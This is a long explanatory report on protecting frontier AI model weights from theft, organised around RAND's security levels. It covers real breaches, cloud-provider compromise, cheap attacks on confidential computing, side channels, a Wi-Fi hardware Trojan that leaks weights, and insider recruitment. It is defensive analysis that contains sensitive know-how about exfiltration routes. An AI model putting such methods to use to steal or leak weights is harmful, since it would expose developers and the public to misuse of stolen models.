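Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In accounts published from January to March 2024, Microsoft described how the group got into its corporate email without using a software flaw:

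| Step | What the group did | RAND's vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed the password of an old test account that had no multifactor authentication | Password guessing, helped by incorrect configuration |
| 2 | Took control of an old test application that still had high permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems | Expanding illegitimate access, helped by incorrect configuration |
| 3 | Created new applications and a new user account to approve them, then gave the applications access to mailboxes | Expanding illegitimate access |
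| 4 | Read and copied emails of senior leaders and of security and legal staff | The goal of the first stage |
| 5 | Used secrets found in the emails to try to get into other systems, and reached some source code | Exposed credentials |

The group, a state service, started in late November 2023 with a vector that scores 2 for an amateur. Microsoft detected the attack about six weeks later, on 12 January 2024. Microsoft had multifactor authentication, but not on this account, and the application in step 2 didn't need it.

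For SL2, RAND advises leaving no blind spots, and this case shows how hard that is in a large company. If 99.9% of 100,000 accounts have the right protection, 100 don't. The second mistake also mattered, because without the application's old permissions, the test account probably wouldn't have gotten the group any further.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues omit password guessing and alternative logins from their list of attack vectors for algorithmic insights. This may be because defences against them overlap with those against other vectors, but a team using only that list should still check for old accounts with weak passwords.

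### The theft of Snowflake customers' data

Snowflake stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. In the spring of 2024, a criminal group logged in to many of its customers' accounts, copied their data and demanded money. Mandiant, which investigated, reported in June that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might be affected.

The attack started with usernames and passwords that infostealers had collected, some as early as 2020. RAND would class buying or reusing such leaked passwords as expanding illegitimate access. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them for games and pirated software, so another vector, vendors with access to information, also applies.

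Attackers could log in to Snowflake customers' accounts with stolen passwords because the affected accounts didn't use multifactor authentication, some customers hadn't changed their passwords in years, and none of the affected customers had limited logins to trusted networks. The attackers could then download whatever the account was allowed to read. Mandiant found no evidence that a breach of Snowflake's own systems had caused the thefts.

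AT&T lost records of the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers. Criminals offering data from Ticketmaster claimed to have 1.3 terabytes, an amount in the range of a large model's weights, though Ticketmaster's owner didn't confirm the figure. Customers of a data service expect to run large queries, so a big download may look normal. A frontier developer should find it easier to notice someone downloading its weights, provided that few accounts can read the files and someone monitors access to them.

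### What is different at an AI developer

Many researchers may have broad access to the weights because they need to run experiments on large models. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether to limit that access. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless the company cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Each authorised person adds a laptop and a set of session tokens that attackers could target, and another person they could impersonate.

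A stolen employee login can also help an attacker who never reaches the weights file. RAND notes that the attacker might use it to reset the limit on a customer's queries and collect enough answers to train a copy of the model.

AI developers also depend on many service accounts to move data, start training runs and test models, and the keys to these accounts easily end up in code. RAND cites a rate of 5.5 leaked secrets per 1,000 code updates on the code-sharing site GitHub. At that rate, 200 researchers who each made 20 updates a week would leak 22 secrets a week. In November 2025, Wiz reported that 65% of 50 leading AI companies had leaked working secrets on GitHub.

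In one case, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a key that gave access to dozens of private models. Krebs on Security, a security news site, reported in May 2025 that a firm scanning for leaked secrets had warned the employee on 2 March, but that the key still worked on 30 April. The key let people query the models but not download them, so this was a failure of credential handling rather than a theft of weights.

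AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add a newer kind of account. An agent that writes code or runs experiments needs credentials for the systems it uses. Developers may find it easiest to give the agent access to everything its user can reach, but then anyone who steals the agent's token gets that access too.

In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, and used them to copy data from the customer records of hundreds of companies. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers then searched the data for more credentials, including cloud keys and Snowflake tokens. The attack didn't require a mistake by the companies' employees, and their security keys didn't stop it, because the agent had permission to connect without them.

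An AI developer can reduce this risk by giving each agent its own account, with access only to what the task needs and tokens that expire when the task ends. SL1 already includes the principle of least privilege, which limits each account to the permissions it needs. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because the developer may not know in advance which systems the agent will need.

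## What if the cloud provider is compromised?

An AI developer that rents its computers relies on a cloud provider to check logins, keep customers apart and guard the buildings. But none of RAND's 38 vectors is called "cloud". Instead, the risk falls under several of them:

- **Services and equipment the organization uses** includes ChaosDB, a set of flaws that let an outsider take over customers' accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.
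- **Vendors with access to information** covers contractors who help to configure a company's servers.
- **Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities** includes the cloud login tokens that the SolarWinds hackers forged.
- **Side-channel attacks** include leaks between customers whose programs share a processor's cache, its small, fast memory.

Under SL1, the provider's data centres count as a protection, and any company that stores its weights with a standard provider meets SL2's requirement for guarded data centres. This makes sense against weak attackers, since a large provider can afford more guards and security engineers than most of its customers.

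When the risk is spread across many vectors, a security team could check every one without noticing that several defences depend on the same company. Suppose a developer has two layers of defence, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the layers fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. But if both run on one provider's systems, and an attacker has a 2% chance of getting far enough into the provider to disable both, the total rises to about 3%. Adding six more layers on the same provider would only lower it to about 2%, because the same attacker could disable those too.

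Some common defences also depend on the cloud provider being secure. At SL2, for example, a company encrypts its weights and stores the keys in a key management system, such as the Google product RAND gives as an example. If one provider stores both the weights and the keys, encryption may do little against someone who controls that provider.

### The layers of a hosted system

| Layer | What it does | What an attacker who controls it could reach |
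|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Checks logins and issues tokens | Anything the impersonated accounts can open |
| Control plane | Creates machines, attaches storage and sets permissions | Stored copies of the weights, by copying a disk or changing who can read it |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical computer into virtual machines for different customers | The memory of every virtual machine on that computer |
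| Accelerators | The AI chips that run the model, with their drivers | Weights in the chips' memory, including data that a previous program left behind |
| Staff | Run and repair everything above | Anything from one discarded disk to the whole control plane |

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the chips need them decrypted to run the model. An attacker who has compromised the hypervisor can read them from memory while the model is running. An attacker who has compromised the identity service may not need to break the encryption, because the system decrypts files for any user who appears to be authorized. The identity service and control plane are probably the most attractive targets for a state, since they can be reached remotely and cover many machines.

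### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations that used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to China. A single stolen key made this possible, according to *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

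Microsoft uses signing keys to mark login tokens as genuine, so anyone who has a key can forge tokens. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed this. The key should never have worked for business or government email, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let the hackers use it to open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

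The US State Department noticed the intrusion first, on 15 June. Its security staff had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of access to mailbox items. Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a premium licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft initially assumed that the hackers had stolen credentials or compromised a device, and discovered the forged tokens only on 26 June. By then, the hackers had downloaded about 60,000 State Department emails.

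Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, so they could have had it for years before anyone caught them using it. The company had published a likely cause in September 2023 and told the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until the following March. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) adds that Microsoft did not know when the group had discovered that consumer keys also worked for enterprise accounts.

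Storm-0558 stole emails, and the case doesn't establish that the same key would have opened a developer's stored weights. But, as with SolarWinds, the customers' own login checks didn't protect them. An AI developer in the same position would depend on its own monitoring, so it should get detailed logs of access to the weights and have someone read them. SL1 treats standard providers alike, but the choice of provider also matters, because the Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

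Stealing the secret material behind a protocol scores only 2 for OC4. But a state that steals a cloud provider's key can use it against many customers, so the effort is more worthwhile than one would expect from the score for a single customer.

### A flaw that let one customer reach others

In 2024, the security company Wiz reported that its researchers had uploaded a malicious model to Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and used it to run their own commands on the service. From inside their container, which is supposed to isolate a program from others, they reached a shared queue that handled other customers' requests. An attacker could have read or changed those customers' prompts and results.

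Wiz said that Replicate fixed the flaw promptly and that no customer data was compromised. The researchers showed a way to reach other customers' requests, but did not demonstrate the theft of a frontier model's weights. The example is still useful because uploading a model was a normal use of the service.

Container software can also have flaws that affect many providers at once. In July 2025, Wiz described a flaw in a widely used Nvidia toolkit that let a malicious container take control of the computer it ran on. Wiz demonstrated the attack but did not report any real-world use of it. At SL3, the weights no longer share machines with other organizations, which removes the easiest version of this attack, but an attacker who gets into the provider's own management systems could still reach a dedicated machine.

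### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even from the provider. The processor keeps data encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Software outside the TEE, including the hypervisor, can't read the decrypted data.

The owner of the weights also needs to know that the remote machine has a genuine TEE running the right software. This check is called attestation, and in simplified form it works as follows:

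1. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded into the TEE.
2. The TEE creates a pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and the public key, using a secret that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The developer's own server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version it has approved.
4. If both are correct, the server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this TEE can open it.

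A trusted execution environment (TEE) could stop an attacker with a forged login, provided that the developer's server never releases the key on the basis of a login alone. The developer no longer has to trust the hypervisor or most of the provider's staff with the contents of memory, but still has to trust the chip's designer, the manufacturer's signing keys and the software inside the TEE. If a flaw in that software makes it output the weights, the TEE won't prevent it.

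RAND includes confidential computing in SL4, with three conditions. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be created in the TEE and never leave it, and the TEE must run only audited code that returns nothing except the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was an important next step. But in mid-2024 RAND judged that it wasn't ready for production, and noted that the versions on AI chips lacked protection against physical attacks.

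### Cheap attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, each using a small device placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needed about $50 of equipment. WireTap and TEE.fail, from teams that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, each needed less than $1,000.

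WireTap and TEE.fail exploited a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address always gives the same encrypted result, so someone who records the traffic can recognize repeated values and use them to work out secrets. WireTap targeted an older type of memory, while TEE.fail worked on newer servers with Intel and AMD processors. Battering RAM instead redirected memory addresses after the computer's startup checks.

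The TEE.fail team extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TEE, so a developer's server might send it the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers also used forged reports to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The attack closely resembles the Storm-0558 breach, in which a stolen signing key also made false credentials look genuine.

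Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair description, but it means the products don't meet RAND's first condition for SL4.

An OC1 attacker could afford the equipment, but getting physical access to a suitable server is much harder. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's ordinary software. A dishonest technician at the provider would be well placed to carry out such an attack. An attacker could also extract a key from a server bought for the purpose, so a developer can reduce the risk by accepting attestation reports only from specific machines in data centres it has checked.

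Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin systems would extend confidential computing across a whole rack of processors. Frontier models are too large for one chip, so this would make confidential computing more practical to use, but it wouldn't by itself prevent the physical attacks.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security. Implementing confidential computing came fourth for importance, but neither it nor secure hardware for weights was among the six most cost-effective priorities. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote the paper and also worked on RAND's 2024 report, so the ranking isn't entirely independent support for RAND's view.

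### Modules that never release the weights

Companies already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can use a secret key without revealing it. For SL5, RAND proposed similar devices that would hold a whole model. The weights would stay inside, and the device would only run the model or fine-tune it (train it further). Hardware would enforce these limits, so even an administrator who controlled all the surrounding software couldn't make the device release the weights.

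A specialized module goes further than confidential computing on a general-purpose processor, where a developer can approve new software that has a flaw or outputs the weights. The module would have far fewer functions to attack. Customers could still try to copy the model through its answers, and the fine-tuning function would need strict limits because it could leak information about the weights.

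In 2024, RAND knew of no working device like this. Engineers would have to decide how to split a model too big for one module, how to copy weights to new modules when demand rises, and how freely researchers could change the model. RAND also required an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, but the standard has only four levels, so the intended strength is unclear.

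Participants in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance. The paper describes it as something to "design and build", so developers may not be able to buy one soon.

### What each level requires, and what changes with several providers

| Level | What RAND asks of hosted weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Standard cloud data centres; encryption where practical |
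| SL2 | Stronger encryption, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | A cloud network dedicated to sensitive data; no machines shared with other organizations; no third-party service with access to the weights |
| SL4 | At least a separate room for the developer's hardware; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Secure modules for running models commercially; otherwise a completely isolated network |

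SL3's ban on third-party access is hard to reconcile with cloud hosting. If the provider's administrators can read the machine's memory, they have access in practice, regardless of the contract. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4's isolation requirements, although a more specialized service might.

Using several providers keeps a model available if one of them fails, but gives a thief more places to steal the weights from. If each provider has an independent 5% chance per year of a breach that exposes the weights, the chance of at least one breach is about 14% with three providers. A developer at SL4 with two providers and SL2 with a third has roughly SL2 protection against theft. Providers may also use different AI chips, and the developer has to check the protections on each type.

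Limits on outgoing data need to cover all the providers together. At SL4, RAND suggests a limit of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year for each protected site. It warns that a thief might need only 4 bits of each weight for a model that still works well. If the developer stores 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy is a quarter of the size. A thief using the full allowance would need five years to take that copy from one site, but only 20 months from three sites.

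## Can physical intrusion or a tampered supplier reach the weights?

Fourteen vectors involve getting physically close to the machines, bypassing network isolation, or tampering with something the developer buys or downloads. A cap on outgoing data won't stop a thief who carries out a disk, and it may not stop theft through a chip that someone altered before the developer bought it. The table gives RAND's scores, and its last column shows where defences should begin, based on the first score above 1.

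| Category | Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Planted portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | SL1 |
| Physical | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Physical | Access to devices elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Physical | Evasion of locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Physical | Penetration of hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
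| Physical | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Physical | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |
| Nontrivial access | Air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | SL3 |
| Nontrivial access | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Nontrivial access | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Supply chain | Code taken into the codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
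| Supply chain | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| AI-specific | Machine-learning supply chain compromise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |

Physical defences begin at SL1, supplier defences at SL2 and defences against nontrivial access at SL3. Five of the fourteen vectors score 1 for every attacker below state level. The full table of 38 has nine such vectors, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text.

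### Planted devices and break-ins

An attacker can start without going near the server room. An amateur with $1,000 could leave five $180 remote-control USB cables around an office and wait for someone to plug one in. An $80 USB drive can type commands as if it were a keyboard. In 2008, malware got into the US Department of Defense on a USB device that someone had found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. That infection led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

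None of the main SL1 measures specifically addresses planted devices, though commercial security software and basic staff training come closest. RAND considers it more reliable to configure computers to refuse unapproved devices than to ask employees not to plug them in.

Direct access takes more nerve, but not always much skill. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keyloggers, which record what people type, at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Disk encryption wouldn't have stopped them, because a keylogger can record the password when an authorised person enters it. The risk of arrest deters some attackers, but RAND points out that a capable organisation can anonymously hire local criminals for a simple break-in.

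If the office is well guarded, an attacker can look for a laptop in a home, hotel or airport. States have an advantage because their border officials can demand to see a traveller's devices. According to news reports, someone was believed to have copied the contents of the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, on a trip to China in 2007. A company at SL2 keeps its weights off laptops, but a researcher's laptop may still hold session tokens that give access to the systems where the weights are stored.

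The remaining physical vectors are aimed at better-protected sites. Attackers can disable or deceive electronic locks and cameras, or send trained agents who drug or fight the guards. They can also attack a device's internal protections. For example, freezing memory chips with liquid nitrogen preserves their contents long enough for an attacker to restart the machine and read out an encryption key.

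RAND gives all three a score of 1 for OC3, but two of its own cases make that score look low. A group of activists got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras and, in some cases, the internal networks of the companies that used them. In Chicago, thieves incapacitated a guard at a data facility and took server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. Neither group was after model weights, and the scores count only attacks that bring someone closer to the weights. Even so, a company below SL4 shouldn't assume that only a state would try such attacks.

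The score for penetrating hardware may also be out of date, because the 2025 attacks on confidential computing were cheap. A dishonest data centre technician, who falls under OC3, already has access to the servers.

### Why military takeover is on the list

RAND thinks a state could seize a data centre without much difficulty, since armies train for much harder targets. The enormous cost and probable retaliation deter such an attack, but they might not be enough if a model became important enough to fight over. RAND cites a foreign military's attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

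Including the vector also affects what a company has to plan for. Guards who could hold off a burglar until the police arrive can't hold off an army, but the company can still try to make sure that soldiers capture nothing useful. The SL5 benchmark bans any back-up method of recovering encryption keys, so if staff destroyed the keys and cut the power in time, the captured disks would be unreadable. This would work only if the company had prepared for it and no unencrypted copy existed.

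For less extreme attacks, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. Anyone entering passes through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can follow an authorised person in. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. If sensitive material is outside a locked container, guards must answer an alarm within 5 minutes.

Few companies could meet these rules in an existing building. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. He estimated that building such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, commercial operators are adding biometric checkpoints, which help against impostors but fall well short of defending against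 such an operation.

### How attackers cross an air gap

People still carry files and equipment in and out of an air-gapped network. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, entered Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz this way. Once a mechanic's USB device had infected a computer at the plant, the malware searched for the controllers that ran the centrifuges. It then changed the centrifuges' speed until many failed, while showing the operators normal readings.

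Stuxnet had to get code into an isolated network, but someone stealing weights from one would also have to get terabytes of data out. An insider with a large USB drive could carry the data out in one trip. Without an insider, malware would have to copy itself onto a drive that staff use for ordinary transfers, hide the stolen data there and wait for someone to plug the drive into an internet-connected computer. A large model might take many such trips.

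The security company ESET, cited by RAND, identified 17 malware systems that used USB drives to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, and suspected states of making all of them. Almost half could receive commands and send back results, and many had run for years before anyone noticed.

Isolation also fails by accident. One expert told RAND that tests on classified American networks, whose operators take isolation very seriously, found about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year. An AI developer that moves code and data in and out of an isolated network every day should expect similar lapses and test for them.

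Malware inside a computer can also send data out without a drive. Researchers have made computers transmit data as ultrasound from their internal speakers and as radio signals from their cables and memory. These channels are usually slow, so they are better suited to stealing passwords than model weights.

### What a slow leak can carry

Side channels exist because a processor's power use, radio emissions and, for some calculations, running time vary with the numbers it handles. In one case cited by RAND, researchers extracted decryption keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment. In another, a speed-enhancing feature of Apple's processors leaked secret keys.

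The experts' disagreement over side channels probably comes partly from picturing different thefts. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model this way, because the weights are so large and the channel is so slow. But a key that decrypts the weights or opens an account can be tiny. The table compares a 256-bit key, a common size, with one terabyte of weights:

| Speed of the leak | Time for the key | Time for one terabyte |
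|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | About 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | About 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Less than a millisecond | About 3 months |

An expert would score the vector 1 based on the last column but might score it 4 based on the middle column. The middle column fits RAND's definition better because the scores count partial progress. A thief with the key still needs to get the encrypted weights from somewhere else, such as a stolen backup.

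Newer experiments show how hard it is to read the weights themselves. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe directly above the chip of a small Nvidia computer running a simple neural network. They chose inputs so that each result depended on a single weight. For every possible value of that weight, they predicted how the chip's power use would vary, then picked the value whose prediction best matched the measured signals.

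The attack recovered all 288 weights in the network's first layer, using an average of 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, while an earlier attack needed millions. A model with a trillion weights has about 3.5 billion times as many, spread over many chips that work in parallel.

Horvath and colleagues also tested a language model with about a billion weights on a powerful consumer graphics card. An antenna picked up the card's emissions from a metre away through glass, and statistical tests found signals that depended on the weights. Detecting such a signal is much easier than recovering the weights from it. They estimate that finding each weight could require searching up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) possibilities. The attacker would also have to hold part of the calculation fixed, which may not be practical in a language model.

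They consider the attack more realistic against a company that has adapted a public model by training a small set of extra weights, because a thief would need to steal only those. This doesn't help someone stealing a frontier model whose weights are all secret. A model's prompts and answers are also a small target, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) investigates whether emissions from small devices can reveal them.

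An eavesdropper who taps the cable between two data centres could capture a whole model as the developer copies it from one to the other. The score for eavesdropping rises from 2 for OC3 to 4 for OC4, probably because states can get access to communications networks. Encryption is the main defence, and SL2 already forbids sending weights over unencrypted connections. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so a flaw or backdoor in one doesn't expose the data.

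Microphones can pick up information that encryption doesn't protect, such as a conversation about who holds the keys. According to RAND, the Soviet Union could listen from 1,600 feet away with a laser microphone by 1947, and a basic one now costs a few dollars to build.

### How a supplier becomes a way in

An attacker who can't break into an AI developer may break into a company the developer trusts. Hackers stole financial data on 110 million customers of the retailer Target after getting into its network through the heating and cooling system. At SL3, RAND recommends that companies monitor and secure their whole supply chain, including air conditioning.

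Outside code is harder to check because modern software contains so much of it. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Someone had spent more than two years helping the project and earning its maintainer's trust before adding it. A company that reviewed only its software's reputation, as SL1 requires, would probably have accepted XZ Utils.

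Supply-chain attacks suit states because one success can reach thousands of organizations. Criminals can use them too, and RAND scores attacks through equipment and through outside code at 4 each for OC3. Breaking into a vendor that holds the company's data is less direct and scores only 2 for OC3, since the vendor must have something that helps the attacker reach the weights.

AI-specific supply chain attacks target the parts of the supply chain that only AI developers use, including AI chips, training software, labelled data and models made by others. In December 2022, attackers published a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models. People who installed a test version of PyTorch got the malicious package instead of the real component, and it copied sensitive data from their machines.

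Tampering with data or models usually damages a model's behaviour without revealing its weights. But RAND notes that it can help a thief if a security system relies on the tampered model, for example to spot malicious network traffic. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes draft guidance on AI data centres from NIST, the US standards agency, that covers hardware, software, and datasets and models.

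### Two recent attacks that reached AI companies

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use language models from many companies. People were downloading the package more than 3 million times a day. The poisoned versions searched each computer they ran on for cloud keys, passwords and other credentials. PyPI, the public library that distributed the package, blocked those versions within hours. The attackers had reportedly obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, a tool that developers use to find security flaws.

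A week later, Mercor, which recruits experts to help AI companies train their models, told TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected. Public accounts describe the theft of credentials and company data, not model weights. Still, stealing a cloud key from a researcher's machine could be the first step towards stealing weights.

The other case involved a vendor, the analytics company Mixpanel. In November 2025, an intruder there exported data about some users of OpenAI's API, including names and email addresses. OpenAI said that its own systems had not been breached, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The data was useful mainly for writing convincing phishing emails, which fits the low score for vendors. A breach at a vendor that managed OpenAI's servers would have been much more serious.

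### A chip that leaks weights over Wi-Fi

Someone who designs or manufactures a chip can build in a way to leak the model's weights. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) built a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a circuit. It targeted a device that runs an AI model and uses Wi-Fi.

Every Wi-Fi transmission consists of frames, and each frame starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver lock on to the signal. The Trojan reads one byte of the weights from memory and encodes it in this pattern, weakening certain frequencies by 15% for a 1 and leaving them unchanged for a 0. An ordinary receiver still works normally and discards the pattern. The attacker's receiver, which has to be within Wi-Fi range, records the changes and rebuilds the weights byte by byte.

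Barbaza and colleagues used one programmable radio board as the victim and another as the attacker. The Trojan increased the circuit's use of logic by about 1%. They calculated a speed of 3,105 bytes per second on a busy connection, which gives these times:

| Model | Purpose | Size | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, compressed | Reading handwritten digits | 61 KB | 20 seconds |
| LeNet5 | Reading handwritten digits | 247 KB | 79 seconds |
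| YOLO11n | Finding objects in images | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Gesture network | Recognising hand and arm movements | 17 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifying images | 22 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

With a strong signal, a single received copy of each model was as accurate as the original. With the weakest signal that still supports reliable fast Wi-Fi, about 7 bits in 10,000 arrived wrong, and every model except the compressed LeNet5 became much less accurate. Receiving the weights nine times and taking the most common value for each bit solved the problem, but the largest model would then take almost 18 hours to receive. The accuracy result for YOLO11n is weak evidence because the test set came from a collection of only eight images.

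The experiment's conditions were far from those of a data centre. The board had no AI chip, so Barbaza and colleagues supplied the weights from outside, and data centre servers normally communicate over cables. The attacker would also need help from the chip's designer or manufacturer. At the experiment's speed, leaking one terabyte would take about ten years. Leaking a 256-bit decryption key would take about a hundredth of a second, but the thief would also need the encrypted weights.

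It does show that checking a finished chip may not be enough, because the owner has no original design to compare it with and taking the chip apart destroys it. For the top security level, Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices around the weights, shield the rooms against radio signals and physically limit how fast data can leave. These measures would stop this Trojan even if nobody knew it was there. Thiergart and colleagues also require companies to test components for counterfeits and tampering. Nevo wants the US government to map the shipping routes of AI hardware to find where someone could alter it in transit.

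## Who can reach the weights through people or permitted access?

Someone with permission to work with the weights can help a thief despite shielded rooms and limits on how fast data can leave. RAND's human intelligence category contains five vectors. In four, an attacker recruits, threatens, places or pressures someone. In the fifth, organizationally approved access, the company's leaders agree to let the attacker in.

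### How attackers recruit help

Employees who would refuse to help a spy, or would report one, may not recognize the approach. RAND points out that attackers can hide who they are and what they want. They can also choose a story that suits the employee. Someone who thinks the company is too secretive may hear an appeal for openness, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly may hear a plan to slow it down. The first contact often looks like a business offer, an academic invitation or a new friendship.

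An attacker could also disguise a bribe, for example by paying an engineer to try out a "demo product" that gives the attacker access to the engineer's computer. RAND's examples of bribery and cooperation include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who claimed he spied only for money, and Ana Montes, who opposed US policy in Central America and spied for Cuba for well over a decade while working in American intelligence.

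Extortion uses a threat instead of a payment. Attackers might persuade someone to copy one harmless-looking file, then threaten to report them unless they copy more. States can also jail people or threaten their relatives. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten them. The most direct protection, guards and counterintelligence support for staff, appears only at SL5.

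In candidate placement, a state trains agents before they apply for sensitive jobs. It can do this without a particular company in mind, because many employers look for similar candidates. RAND's examples include Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union.

Organizational leverage works on the company as a whole. An investor might recommend a partnership with another institution whose software then gets legitimate access to the company's systems, and the company may never realize what has happened. RAND's example is a US accusation that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, used its ordinary business with US companies to steal trade secrets. RAND's example of approved access is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with court authorization, which is closer to legal compulsion than to a secret payment.

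Some of these cases would fit another vector better. Montes agreed to help Cuba before she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency, so her case looks more like candidate placement. RAND uses Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer, as an example of placement, but she had worked at the company for years before border officers found its documents in her luggage. In 2012, a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets and acquitted her of economic espionage. The distinction matters to employers because a check at hiring can only catch people who already have something to hide.

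### Why SL2 leaves insiders out

RAND's experts disagreed about many of the scores for human intelligence attacks but agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An insider already has a valid account, knowledge of the systems and a reason to be there, so many defences designed to detect outsiders don't help.

The SL2 threat model excludes insiders because RAND puts them in OC3, so defences against them start at SL3. This follows from the definitions and does not imply that the risk is small. An unhappy engineer can still steal the weights from a company that fully meets the SL2 benchmark.

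The SL3 measures are also much more disruptive. Researchers can no longer read the weights directly, and RAND notes that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need that access. RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a restricted interface, and at most 50 to work with them on an isolated network.

Suppose each authorized person has a 0.1% chance per year of helping a thief. The chance that at least one person does so in a given year is about 39% with 500 people and about 5% with 50. Nobody knows the true rate, but the calculation shows why some experts wanted so few people to have access.

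SL3 also includes an insider programme, in which the company runs background checks, screens people with access every six months, and trains staff to recognize and report suspicious approaches. In almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest, according to a US Department of Defense report that RAND cites. An easy way to report concerns could therefore catch some insiders early, though not those who behave normally.

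RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to access. Many experts consider decoys ineffective, and an insider who knows where the real weights are may never access one.

### The Google engineer who took AI secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the infrastructure for its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he moved confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but the case did not concern model weights.

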